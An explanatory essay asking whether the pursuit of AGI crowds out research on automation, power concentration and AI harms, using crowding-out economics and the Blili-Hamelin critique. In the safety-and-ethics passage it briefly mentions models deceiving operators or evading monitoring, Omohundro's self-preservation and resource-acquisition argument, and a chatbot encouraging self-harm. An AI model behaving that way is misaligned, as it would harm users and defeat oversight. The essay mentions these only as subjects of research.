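# Does the pursuit of human-level AI crowd out other AI research priorities?

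## The goal of human-level AI and the research it is said to displace

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Most people in the field now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some of the largest AI companies have made it their main aim. Critics say that this aim, or the fear surrounding it, takes money, talent and attention away from problems that AI already causes or soon will: the automation of jobs, the concentration of power, and harm to people who use AI or have it used on them. Defenders reply that work on AGI and work on those problems help each other, or that nobody has shown any displacement. Economists would call the alleged effect crowding out, meaning that one line of work is smaller than it would have been because another has grown. Looking for that effect requires knowing what the goal is, and even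 its supporters disagree about that.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the standard is paid work, skills that nobody pays for don't count. A capable assistant that needs a person to direct every step doesn't qualify either, because the system has to be autonomous. OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, so two economists could disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

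The idea of measuring AI against employment predates OpenAI. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010), a history of the field by one of its veterans, describes an "employment test" from 2005 that would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Doing a job acceptably is a lower bar than outperforming the people who hold it.

"Levels of AGI", a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets a different target. It requires breadth across many tasks and performance at or above human level. Pay is not a criterion, and as the title suggests, the paper treats AGI as a matter of degree. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another target, a machine that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) compare both definitions with other prominent ones in *AI Must Embrace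 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

A system could meet one of these targets and miss another. For example, it might work without supervision and write software, keep accounts and settle insurance claims better than the people who do those jobs, yet be unable to remember what it learned a few days earlier. If work of that kind made up most of the economy's value, the system would be AGI under OpenAI's charter, but its poor memory would put it below the standard of a well-educated adult. Another system might think as well as a well-educated adult in every respect but be no better at accounting or programming than the average professional. It would pass the cognitive test but fail OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people at their own jobs. It might also lack hands, which would seriously limit it in plumbing and nursing but wouldn't affect its result on the cognitive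 test. Both systems would presumably earn some grade on DeepMind's scale, though people could disagree about which one.

Goldfeder and colleagues point to a further split between systems that can already do a task and systems that can learn to do it. They conclude that neither industry nor academia has settled on a meaning for the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) decline to define it. They think the shared word gives researchers a false impression that they have a north-star goal, a single distant aim that sets the direction of a whole field. They list this false impression first among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse.

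The disagreement matters to the question of displacement. A laboratory that aims to outperform people at paid work includes automating that work in its definition of success, whereas one that aims at a list of cognitive abilities does not, even if its products end up having the same effect. Estimates of how much research goes into AGI will also vary widely depending on whether a better coding tool counts as a step towards it or as ordinary software.

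### How the goal fell out of favour and came back

The British mathematician Alan Turing made mechanising human-level intelligence an explicit goal in a 1950 paper. The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy (1955) and three colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months on the subject. They started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

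In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. From the 1970s on, researchers had more success with narrower programs called expert systems, which applied the rules of thumb of human specialists in a single area, such as MYCIN for bacterial infections and PROSPECTOR for mineral deposits. Then, in the late 1980s, funding and confidence fell in what people in the field call an AI winter. According to Nilsson, many researchers responded by scaling back their aims. Companies and government agencies wanted better databases, user interfaces, computer networks and word processors, and AI researchers contributed components such as search or speech recognition. Nilsson adds that the emphasis was on helping humans rather than replacing them.

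Against this background, some researchers made the opposite of today's complaint, that specialised work was drawing effort away from general intelligence. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift of emphasis from programs with general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs" that were good at one thing, and predicted a swing back. In the later book, Nilsson described the article as a plea for AI researchers to put more effort into generally intelligent systems in addition to their work on specialised tools. John McCarthy, lead author on the Dartmouth proposal, was blunter in a Stanford lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*. McCarthy said that slow progress and "the demand to exploit what has been discovered" had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI. McCarthy thought that taking the new definitions seriously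 was impeding progress, "especially by students".

In the 1990s, the people who felt crowded out were the ones who wanted human-level AI. Supporters of whichever research programme is losing probably do tend to accuse the winner of displacing it, but the 1990s episode also shows how hard that accusation is to prove. General AI had disappointed its funders, who may have withdrawn some of their money before narrow applications were competing for it. Students may have moved to narrow work because it was producing results. Nilsson also expected future general programs to use specialised ones as tools, as people do. If he was right, the years of narrow work partly contributed to the goal they seemed to displace. Economists call this opposite effect crowding in, where one line of work grows more than it otherwise would have because another has grown.

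The phrase "artificial general intelligence" spread in the 2000s, when enthusiasts wanted to distinguish their work from mainstream AI, which built specialised systems. Ben Goertzel, who chaired an institute that ran AGI conferences, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, did much to popularise it. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers in Florida, had rejected human-level AI as a goal because the world already has plenty of humans and knows how to make more. Nilsson replied that the goal would survive anyway, partly because scientists want to understand the brain and partly because employers would find machines cheaper than staff. Critics worried about job losses could agree with that prediction.

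Within a decade the goal had more corporate backing than its champions in the 1990s ever had. OpenAI put AGI in its mission. In January 2025, at the White House launch of a data-centre venture called Stargate, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that the goal after that would be superintelligence, AI far beyond people in nearly all mental work. Hendrix (2025) recounts the scene in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* and notes that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term, while many AI researchers treat AGI as an explicit or implicit goal.

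The term AGI became somewhat less prominent in OpenAI's public language in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April, uses the abbreviation twice, compared with twelve times in the company's charter, and its first principle is a promise to resist the consolidation of power in the hands of the few. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), on the German technology site heise online, summed up the change in a headline as "Less AGI, more power question". Altman still gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, writes of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and defends buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small, so the change should not be read as a retreat. The number of times a term appears in a public statement is also weak evidence of how a company divides its budget.

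Opposition outside the companies has grown more specific. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes the pursuit of AGI through ever larger general-purpose models as the industry's dominant paradigm, and proposes replacing it with networks of small expert models that would need far less energy. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, want the field to aim at fast learning and specialisation. Both groups are asking for a different way to build powerful AI. Adopting their proposals might move money from one kind of engineering to another without any of it going to research on how AI affects jobs or political power.

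### Automation, power and social harms

The research priorities most often said to be crowded out concern the effects of AI on people. One is automation research, which studies how jobs, pay and bargaining power change when machines take over work that people did. An economist might ask whether call centres that give their staff an AI assistant employ fewer people two years later, or the same number at better wages. Payroll records from companies that adopted the assistant at different times would help answer this.

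Power is concentrated when a few firms, states or people control AI or gain control through it. This worry dates back to at least 1987, when the mathematician Jack Schwartz, quoted by Nilsson, wrote that dictators or small oligarchies might use AI to rule through robot armies and police that needed few human participants. A more immediate question for researchers is how many organisations can still afford to train a leading model, and whether that number falls as the price rises. Belova and colleagues say that the computing power required for large models restricts AI development to a few well-funded organisations.

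Social harms are the damage AI does in use, such as discrimination, deception, surveillance and injury to vulnerable users. A typical research question is whether software that screens job applications rejects qualified candidates from one ethnic group more often than equally qualified candidates from another. Researchers can test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

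Research on these questions needs economists, lawyers, political scientists and sociologists at least as much as machine-learning engineers, and none of it requires a supercomputer. It therefore draws only partly on the people and money that AGI projects use.

Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, come up constantly in arguments about these priorities. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and their field grew out of worry about very capable future machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the 2000s, how to control such machines became a research topic. Steve Omohundro, for example, argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.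 Some of the first organisations to promote AGI were also among the first to worry about it. Goertzel, for instance, was director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to confront both the opportunity and the risk. Safety researchers today also study existing models, testing whether they deceive their operators or evade monitoring. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on people now. They draw on law and the social sciences as well as computer science, and are more likely to study a welfare agency's fraud-detection software than a hypothetical superintelligence. People from both communities work on cases such as a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm, which is both a failure of control and a harm to a vulnerable user. Still, the two communities have often competed for the same attention,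 and each has members who think the other has its priorities wrong.

### Pursuing AGI and worrying about it

People who say that AGI crowds out other priorities may be making either of two claims. The first is that companies and laboratories trying to build AGI take up engineers, computing power and grants that would otherwise be available for other research. The second, usually called the distraction argument, is that talk of human extinction or loss of control takes up attention and resources that would otherwise go to addressing the harms AI causes today.

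Some of the critics in Hendrix's interview, all co-authors of the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, say that the pursuit of AGI displaces other priorities. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher in the humanities, told Hendrix that faith in AGI orients the industry in a way that often comes at the expense of social concerns. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, once worked for a firm that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people, not to build something general. Mitchell sees careful thinking about such technology "sidelined" in favour of AGI. These critics know the field, but showing that the pattern is general would require a count of projects or budgets.

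OpenAI's charter directly answers the claim that pursuing human-level AI displaces other research. In it, the company argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also committed to safety research and pledged to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". On this view, building AGI and protecting society from it are one project. But a pledge is easy to make, and it does not show how many people at the company study the concentration of power.

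The claim that the pursuit of human-level AI crowds out other research is a criticism of the companies pursuing it. The distraction argument is aimed at people who warn of catastrophe, many of whom would like those companies to slow down or stop. Someone can consistently accept one complaint and reject the other. A safety researcher might believe that companies racing to build AGI hire away graduates who would otherwise have studied how to control AI or cushion its effects on wages. The researcher might also think that legislators who have heard about extinction become readier to regulate hiring software, so worry about AGI takes nothing from other causes. A labour lawyer who considers AGI a marketing phrase might think that its investors would never have funded a study of discrimination, so the pursuit takes nothing from such studies. But the lawyer might still object that time a parliamentary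 committee spends on rogue superintelligence is lost to the problem of software that cheats warehouse workers of their breaks.

Different evidence would persuade these two people. Figures on what foundations, universities and companies fund would bear on the safety researcher's complaint about the pursuit of human-level AI, but would mostly not affect the lawyer's complaint. A survey that found people just as concerned about jobs after reading about extinction would challenge the lawyer's view, but need not change any of the safety researcher's opinions.

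## What crowding out means and what would show it

One activity crowds out another when it causes the other to shrink or to grow more slowly than it otherwise would. In the textbook case, a government borrows so much that interest rates rise and companies put off building factories. If AGI research grew while research on wages stagnated, the stagnation might have happened anyway. Even if both grew, competition from AGI research might have slowed research on wages.

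### The displacement rate

A displacement rate puts a number on the claim. Take the amount of other research that would have existed if AGI research had not grown, subtract the amount that actually exists, and divide by the growth in AGI research:

displacement rate = (other research without the AGI growth − actual other research) ÷ growth in AGI research

A displacement rate of one means that each extra unit of AGI research reduces other research by one unit, which is full displacement. A rate of zero means no displacement, and a negative rate means crowding in, where more AGI research leads to more of other research too.

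Health economists have estimated such a rate for insurance. Between 1987 and 1992, the United States opened Medicaid, its public insurance for people on low incomes, to more pregnant women and children, some of whom already had private cover. *Does Public Insurance Crowd out Private Insurance?* (Cutler and Gruber, 1996) estimated that a fall in private cover accompanied about 50 percent of the increase in Medicaid cover, largely because fewer employees took up their employers' plans. The rate depends on the definition. Teaching notes on the study from MIT OpenCourseWare give 31 percent if crowding out means the private cover lost as Medicaid grew, and 49 percent if it means the part of Medicaid's growth that did not reduce the number of uninsured people. A similar rate for research would be harder to estimate, because units of research are much harder to count than insured people.

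A closer parallel to AI comes from energy. Economists building climate models needed to know whether new energy research would displace other research, but they lacked evidence, so they assumed an answer. William Nordhaus assumed a fixed supply of researchers, which meant that any new energy research fully displaced other research. Another group assumed no displacement, on the grounds that energy research and other research support each other. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) tested for displacement, starting with research and development (R&D) spending in 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997. In industries that did little energy research, total R&D did not change when energy research rose elsewhere in the economy, so those industries had not lost R&D spending. Total R&D did not rise in industries that did a lot of energy research, such as oil refining, either.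 There, this pointed to displacement, because new energy projects should have raised the total unless companies were cutting other projects to pay for them.

Popp and Newell considered the evidence from energy-heavy industries uncertain, so they also looked at patents company by company. Popp's short summary of the work, *Where does energy R&D come from?*, reports that each additional alternative-energy patent at the large energy companies meant about one fewer patent of another kind. Car makers showed no such effect. The energy companies seemed to be short of cash, since they patented more when their sales rose, while the car makers did not patent more when theirs did.

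If AI follows the same pattern, displacement is most likely inside organisations that fund both AGI research and other AI work from one limited budget, such as a computer science department or a company's research division. It is less likely in a law faculty that has never done AGI research.

### When the level doubles and the share halves

Suppose that all AI research grows from 100 units to 400, while research on social harms grows from 10 units to 20. For simplicity, suppose also that everything else is AGI research, which grows by 290 units, from 90 to 380. Research on social harms has doubled, which could be cited as evidence against displacement, but its share has halved from 10 percent to 5, which could be cited as evidence for it. Neither figure is enough to show whether displacement occurred, because the displacement rate depends on where the new money would have gone if AGI had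 not attracted it.

| Without the growth in AGI research | Social-harms research would have been | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have paid for more work on social harms | 10 | −0.03 |
| Work on social harms would have doubled anyway | 20 | 0 |
| Some of the new AGI money would have gone to social harms | 40 | 0.07 |
| All of the new AGI money would have gone to social harms | 310 | 1 |

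People who cite the doubling are in effect comparing the actual 20 units with the past 10, while people who cite the halved share are comparing those 20 with the 40 that would have kept pace with the field. Either comparison might be right, but it needs an argument about what funders would have done.

In the 40-unit case, half of the social-harms research that would have existed is missing, even though the displacement rate is only 0.07. An AGI company could truthfully say that 93 percent of the new money took nothing from social-harms research. When one field is 19 times the size of another, it can do serious damage to the smaller one at a very low displacement rate. Full displacement is hardly credible here, since social-harms research would have had to grow 31-fold in the absence of AGI's growth. Publication counts and grant totals show only levels and shares, so anyone who uses them as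 evidence still has to estimate how much research would have existed without that growth.

### What is scarce

The pursuit of human-level AI can crowd out other AI research only if both use a resource that cannot grow fast enough for both. Of the resources they share, money may be the easiest to expand. Someone who buys shares in an AGI company might otherwise have invested in property, and would probably never have paid for a study of hiring software. But research councils and charitable foundations have a set budget for the year, so a grant to one applicant leaves less for the rest.

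Skilled people are harder to find, because training a researcher takes years. Popp cites the economist Austan Goolsbee's finding that increased government support for R&D partly goes into higher pay for existing scientists and engineers, whose number cannot rise quickly. Popp concludes that steady increases in funding work better than surges, since they give people a reason to train. AGI has brought a surge, and although high salaries should eventually draw more people into the field, for some years a machine-learning researcher who joins an AGI laboratory will be unavailable for other work, such as auditing a bank's lending software. The shortage matters less for research that relies on labour economists or lawyers, whom AGI laboratories hire in much smaller numbers.

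Computing power is growing very fast, but mostly inside companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computation used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and 85 percent had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Governments can add public capacity, and Britain has promised to expand its shared AI supercomputers twentyfold by 2030 (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026). For now, pressure on access is rising and some academics have turned to private suppliers, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). University groups that want to train large models can therefore lose out badly, while studies that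 send pairs of invented job applications to employers are hardly affected because they need almost no computing power.

AI researchers build careers on conference places, and people disagree about what limits the number of places. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that conferences reject acceptable papers because every accepted paper comes with a right to present in person and venues have limited space. The chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, deny that this happened in 2025. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), they accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, comfortably fewer than the venue could hold, and kept the acceptance rate close to that of earlier years. In 2026 the conference spread to three sites, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). If places grow in step with submissions,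 extra papers on language models need not displace papers on fairness.

Expert reviewers are the tighter limit. Researchers sent NeurIPS 30,709 papers in 2026, over three times the 2021 number. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, assuming three two-hour reviews per paper. That time comes out of the reviewers' own research. ICLR, another large conference, has responded by limiting each author in 2027 to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. The organisers admit that the rules may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere. For example, a sociologist with three good papers on welfare software and no co-author from machine learning could submit only one of them. Growth in AI research would then be crowding out work on its effects, though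 nobody has shown how often this happens, and the pursuit of AGI is only one reason submissions have grown.

Policymakers' time is the hardest resource to expand. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and a minister can read only so many briefings. But governments can hire more advisers, and a single law can deal with both dangerous models and discriminatory ones. Public attention is limited too, but people who read more about AI may be reading less about football or tax. Attention to AI as a whole can therefore grow for years before more attention to one AI issue has to mean less for another.

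### When researchers cluster too much

Researchers can crowd onto one problem even when only researchers are scarce. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) illustrates this with a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. X-rays give any individual chemist the better chance, so every sensible chemist uses them. In the example, only the models would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure. They would have done better as a group if a few of them had built models, even though they all thought that method was worse.

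To work out how many, Kitcher gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, but by less with each new arrival. With n people, the chance is p(1 − exp(−kn)). Here p is the best chance that any number of people could achieve, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. If N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

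where p₁ belongs to the more promising method and p₂ to the other. Kitcher was writing about two methods for one problem, and assumed that they could not both succeed. The same formula gives the best split between two separate problems of equal value, if the aim is to solve as many as possible on average.

Suppose 100 researchers are divided between two problems. With n researchers, the easier problem has a 0.8(1 − exp(−n/20)) chance of being solved, and the harder one has a 0.5(1 − exp(−n/20)) chance. The best split is about 55 on the easier problem and 45 on the harder one. This is fairly even, although the easier problem is much more promising, because 55 people already bring its chance of success close to its maximum of 0.8.

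Researchers who care about credit will split somewhat differently. Kitcher imagined a community of egoists who all want a prize, and assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning. Each person's chance of winning with a method therefore falls as more people use it. People switch until both methods offer the same chance, which in this example happens at about 65 to 35. Too many choose the easier problem because a newcomer's share of the credit comes partly from the shares of people already working on it.

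| Researchers on easier and harder problem | Chance of solving the easier | Chance of solving the harder | Expected number solved | Loss against the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.20 | none |
| 65 and 35 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.18 | about 1 percent |
| 90 and 10 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.99 | about 17 percent |

Competition for credit does this community very little harm. A 90 to 10 split in favor of the easier problem is much more harmful, because moving one person to the harder problem would add more than thirty times as much there as it would take away from the easier one. Self-interested researchers would not stay at that split if the prizes were equal and shared equally. They would settle there if the prize for solving the easier problem were about 2.2 times as large, even if society valued the two solutions equally. Something like this could happen in AI even if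 nobody misjudged the science, since a company can sell a better coding assistant but would struggle to sell a finding about discrimination.

Kitcher also considered problems on which researchers achieve little until enough of them join. A researcher who leaves a popular problem alone to work on one of these gains almost nothing, so nobody leaves, and a large community can get stuck on the same problem. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can order a whole group to move at once. A foundation that funds a new research centre might do the same today. The case seems relevant to young subjects such as the political effects of very capable AI, where a newcomer may find few colleagues, datasets or journals.

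Headcounts may also understate the loss. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model scientists who must set aside their ordinary research and bear a fixed cost to join the race for a famous problem. Only the first to solve it gets the reward. In one example, a renowned scholar and a mid-career scientist enter. A third scientist, who is just starting out, does not, because with those two in the race her chance of winning is too small to justify the cost. In the outcome Bergstrom and his colleagues consider most plausible, the scientists with the most ability and resources join the race and the others carry on as before. If AGI research recruits in this way, the first people to leave other fields will be their strongest researchers.

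These models leave a lot out. Kitcher's researchers know the odds in advance. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative, developed by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in which researchers discover which approaches work only by exploring them. More important for AI, Kitcher fixed the number of researchers, which he admitted was unreasonable. Suppose that the 100 researchers start at the best split, with 45 on the harder problem, and the easier problem then attracts 100 newcomers from outside the field. The harder problem's share of researchers falls from 45 percent to 22.5 percent, but it still has 45 people and the same chance of a solution. A lopsided field is evidence of displacement only if the people on the popular problem would otherwise have worked on the neglected one.

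### Rival explanations

Even a real decline in research on social harms during a boom in AGI research could have another cause. Commercial incentives are probably the hardest cause to separate from the goal of AGI. Companies selling coding tools and chatbots might hire the same engineers, buy the same chips and neglect the same unprofitable subjects even if nobody had ever mentioned human-level AI. Popp and Newell faced this difficulty with energy research. When fuel becomes expensive, a car maker has reason to drop work on larger, less efficient vehicles and start work on hybrids. Other research then falls as energy research rises, but the price of fuel causes both changes. Evidence that the goal of AGI causes the decline would have to show that companies committed to it fund less research on social harms than companies that sell similar products without that goal.

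Politics can produce the same pattern as crowding out. A new government might cancel grants for research on discrimination because it dislikes the subject, and in the same year subsidise data centres to compete with China. The share of money going to research on social harms would fall sharply, but ending the subsidies would not bring the grants back. Comparing countries, or public funders with private ones, would help to distinguish political cuts from crowding out. Checking the dates would also help, because AGI money did not cause cuts that came before it.

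A common cause can also make several fields grow at once. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people had reason to think about AI, whether they worried about extinction, exam cheating or their jobs. Papers and news stories on all of these subjects could increase without any of them helping the others, so growth in work on discrimination does not show crowding in. Crowding out is still possible, because that work might have grown more if AGI laboratories had not been hiring.

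The Medicaid study dealt with a similar problem by using variation in who was eligible. The equivalent for AI would be growth in AGI research that reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to their other research. For example, an AGI company might open an office near one university because a building was available there, but not near a similar university elsewhere. If research on wages and discrimination then fell at the first university and held steady at the second, commerce, politics and ChatGPT would be poor explanations, since both universities had been exposed to all three.

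## The argument that AGI is a bad goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI is a bad goal for the field. If they are right, it is harder to justify losing other research to it. They made their case at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning in a position paper, in which authors argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. Two of the sixteen authors work at Google, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the project began in 2023, when the researcher Talia Ringer proposed gathering a large group to write a critique of AGI.

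Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers should pursue goals that they can justify on scientific, engineering or social grounds.
2. Six common obstacles, which the authors call traps, make it harder to choose such goals.
3. Treating AGI as the north-star goal of the field makes all six traps worse.
4. Better definitions of AGI would not help enough.
5. Researchers should therefore stop treating AGI as the north-star goal.

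The conclusion is compatible with a laboratory continuing to try to build AGI, as long as the rest of the field does not take its direction from that laboratory. The argument also does not require AGI to be impossible or far away. Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the third and fourth.

None of the premises is that pursuing AGI crowds out other research. They could all be true even if there were as much research on wages or discrimination as there would have been without the goal of AGI. Three of the traps mainly concern the quality of AI research, and the other three could also affect how much of each kind of research gets done.

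### Traps that mainly affect quality

The Illusion of Consensus is harmful because people who believe they already agree on the aim have no reason to discuss what it should be. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives the example of a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as systems that could do anything a person can do at a computer, only better, then retreated to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that a calculator would meet that last description. Margaret Mitchell told Hendrix that the assumed agreement drowns out other ideas about what is worth pursuing. If funders also stopped considering those ideas, this would be a form of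 displacement, but Klein and Buchanan's conversation does not show that they have.

"Supercharging Bad Science" is the problem that a vague goal makes weak research look stronger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe researchers who found that a model could link specific objects with their wider visual context and called this evidence of "imagination". Unless the researchers define imagination, no result could prove them wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that AI researchers confuse engineering, which tests whether a system works, with science, which tests whether it works for the expected reason. Salvaggio compares this to a bridge, which can bear a load without confirming anyone's theory that bridges understand gravity. A related mistake is to find a pattern while exploring data and then present it as something the experiment was designed to test. These problems harm AI research,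 including research on AGI, but they don't take money from other research, such as a study of call-centre wages.

Researchers fall into the trap of Presuming Value-Neutrality when they present a choice about values as a technical matter. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", a proposal by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter to measure how well a system achieves goals across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Their measure gives no special importance to calming a frightened patient. Someone who thinks this should count for more than winning an obscure game disagrees with Legg and Hutter about values, but the mathematical form makes the disagreement hard to see. The trap affects budgets only remotely, since at most it may lead people with no technical training to feel that the choice of goals is none of their business.

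### Traps that could move people and money

A Goal Lottery occurs when a field adopts a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck rather than its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it ranks goals by their economic value. Another example they give is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. High scores bring money and reputation, but they are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use, partly because test questions leak into the training data. These incentives can crowd out other research. If a high score helps a young researcher get a job and a careful study of a welfare agency's software does not, some people who would have preferred to do the study will work on the score instead.

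Generality Debt is named after technical debt, which programmers take on when they choose a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. Developers of a general tool can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Mitchell told Hendrix that developers train a model on newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction about the band NSYNC and pictures of cats, and then call the result general. Because they have not looked closely at what it learned, they cannot predict well how it will behave in a particular setting, such as a hospital. Salvaggio sees a similar postponement in climate policy, where some experts favour using more energy now in the hope that AGI will find a way to solve the climate crisis. Postponing the neglected work, even without cancelling it, harms anyone who needed the results sooner.

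Normalized Exclusion keeps affected communities and other disciplines out of decisions about what to build. One of the paper's examples is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the press reported in December 2024. The two companies had reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a system that gave every doctor free expert advice would not count as AGI if it lost money, while one that excelled at selling advertising might. Doctors and patients might well have chosen a different threshold. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little say in AGI, although most people agree that its purpose is to transform labour.

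People can also be excluded without being turned away. Salvaggio observes that students rarely train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable, so people who doubt AGI tend not to join the laboratories that decide how to pursue it. This could increase displacement, because the laboratories lose critics who might have directed some of their money to social questions, or reduce it, because those critics remain available to universities and charities. The authors also argue that the cost of computing power excludes most researchers from AGI work.

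### The recommendations and the rebuttal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers be much more specific about their goals, because developers can quietly substitute their own aims for a vague one. A specific goal would be to help radiographers find more tumours without raising more false alarms, since a hospital could check whether a system had done it. They also want the field to pursue many goals using many approaches, and to include users, affected people, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data in choosing those goals.

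Of these recommendations, only the call for many goals is directly about reallocating resources. The authors suggest spreading computing power more evenly among different goals and approaches instead of investing most of it in AGI. But they accept that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in an emergency such as the climate crisis.

They take seriously the alternative view that AGI is a good goal in need of a better definition, and admit that they cannot rule out attempts to fix the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. They praise "Levels of AGI", the Google DeepMind paper, for separating disagreements that earlier accounts had mixed together. That paper's grades resemble the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and a standard of this kind could tie each grade to particular risks.

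They have three replies. People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The word also has a cultural meaning that no definition can control, so interested parties can attach hopes or fears to it in order to ask for more power and money. Their third reply is that if the field does need a single goal, they would prefer "the support and benefit of human beings".

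The reply about unity works only against people who want AGI to be the single overarching goal. If a laboratory defined AGI precisely and pursued it as one project among many, most of the paper's objections would no longer apply. The paper's own overarching goal is also at least as vague as AGI. The paper answers that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular users or patients. That is true, but those checks make only the smaller goals more specific.

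Later events give more support to the reply about hype. Mitchell predicted in March 2025 that people would declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition or a test. Detailed definitions had been available for years.

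The AGI Society's report also shows how much a definition of AGI would have to settle. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone deciding whether Astra is AGI would first have to decide which set-up is fair. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term used to appear only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

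### How much worse does AGI make things?

The premise that AGI makes the traps worse has the least evidence. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but that the vagueness of the word makes them much worse. The paper similarly describes unequal resources as a problem in all AI research that is particularly stark when AGI is the goal. This may be right, but the paper does not measure how much worse AGI makes these problems.

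Researchers could test whether the pursuit of AGI encourages bad science by collecting papers that present their results as steps towards AGI and matching each one with a technically similar paper that does not mention it. They could then count how many papers in each group state in advance what result would disprove their claims. If the two groups did equally well, giving up AGI as a goal would not reduce the problem.

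Some of the paper's examples don't involve AGI. It cites the decades in which researchers neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's leading models, while companies invested heavily in expert systems. But expert systems were narrow products with specific purposes, and their boom came when human-level AI was out of favour. The paper also cites image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, an error first reported in 2015 and still occurring more than eight years later, and predictive policing programs that police forces used without adequate evidence that they worked. These were also narrow tools. A field can choose a specific goal for bad reasons and exclude the people it affects, so specificity alone would not have prevented these failures.

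Whether these traps displace other research is also uncertain. The Goal Lottery and Normalized Exclusion could plausibly lead the pursuit of AGI to draw people and computing power away from other work, but the paper does not estimate how they would otherwise have been used. It also does not separate the effect of the goal from that of ordinary commercial incentives.

### What a general system is good for

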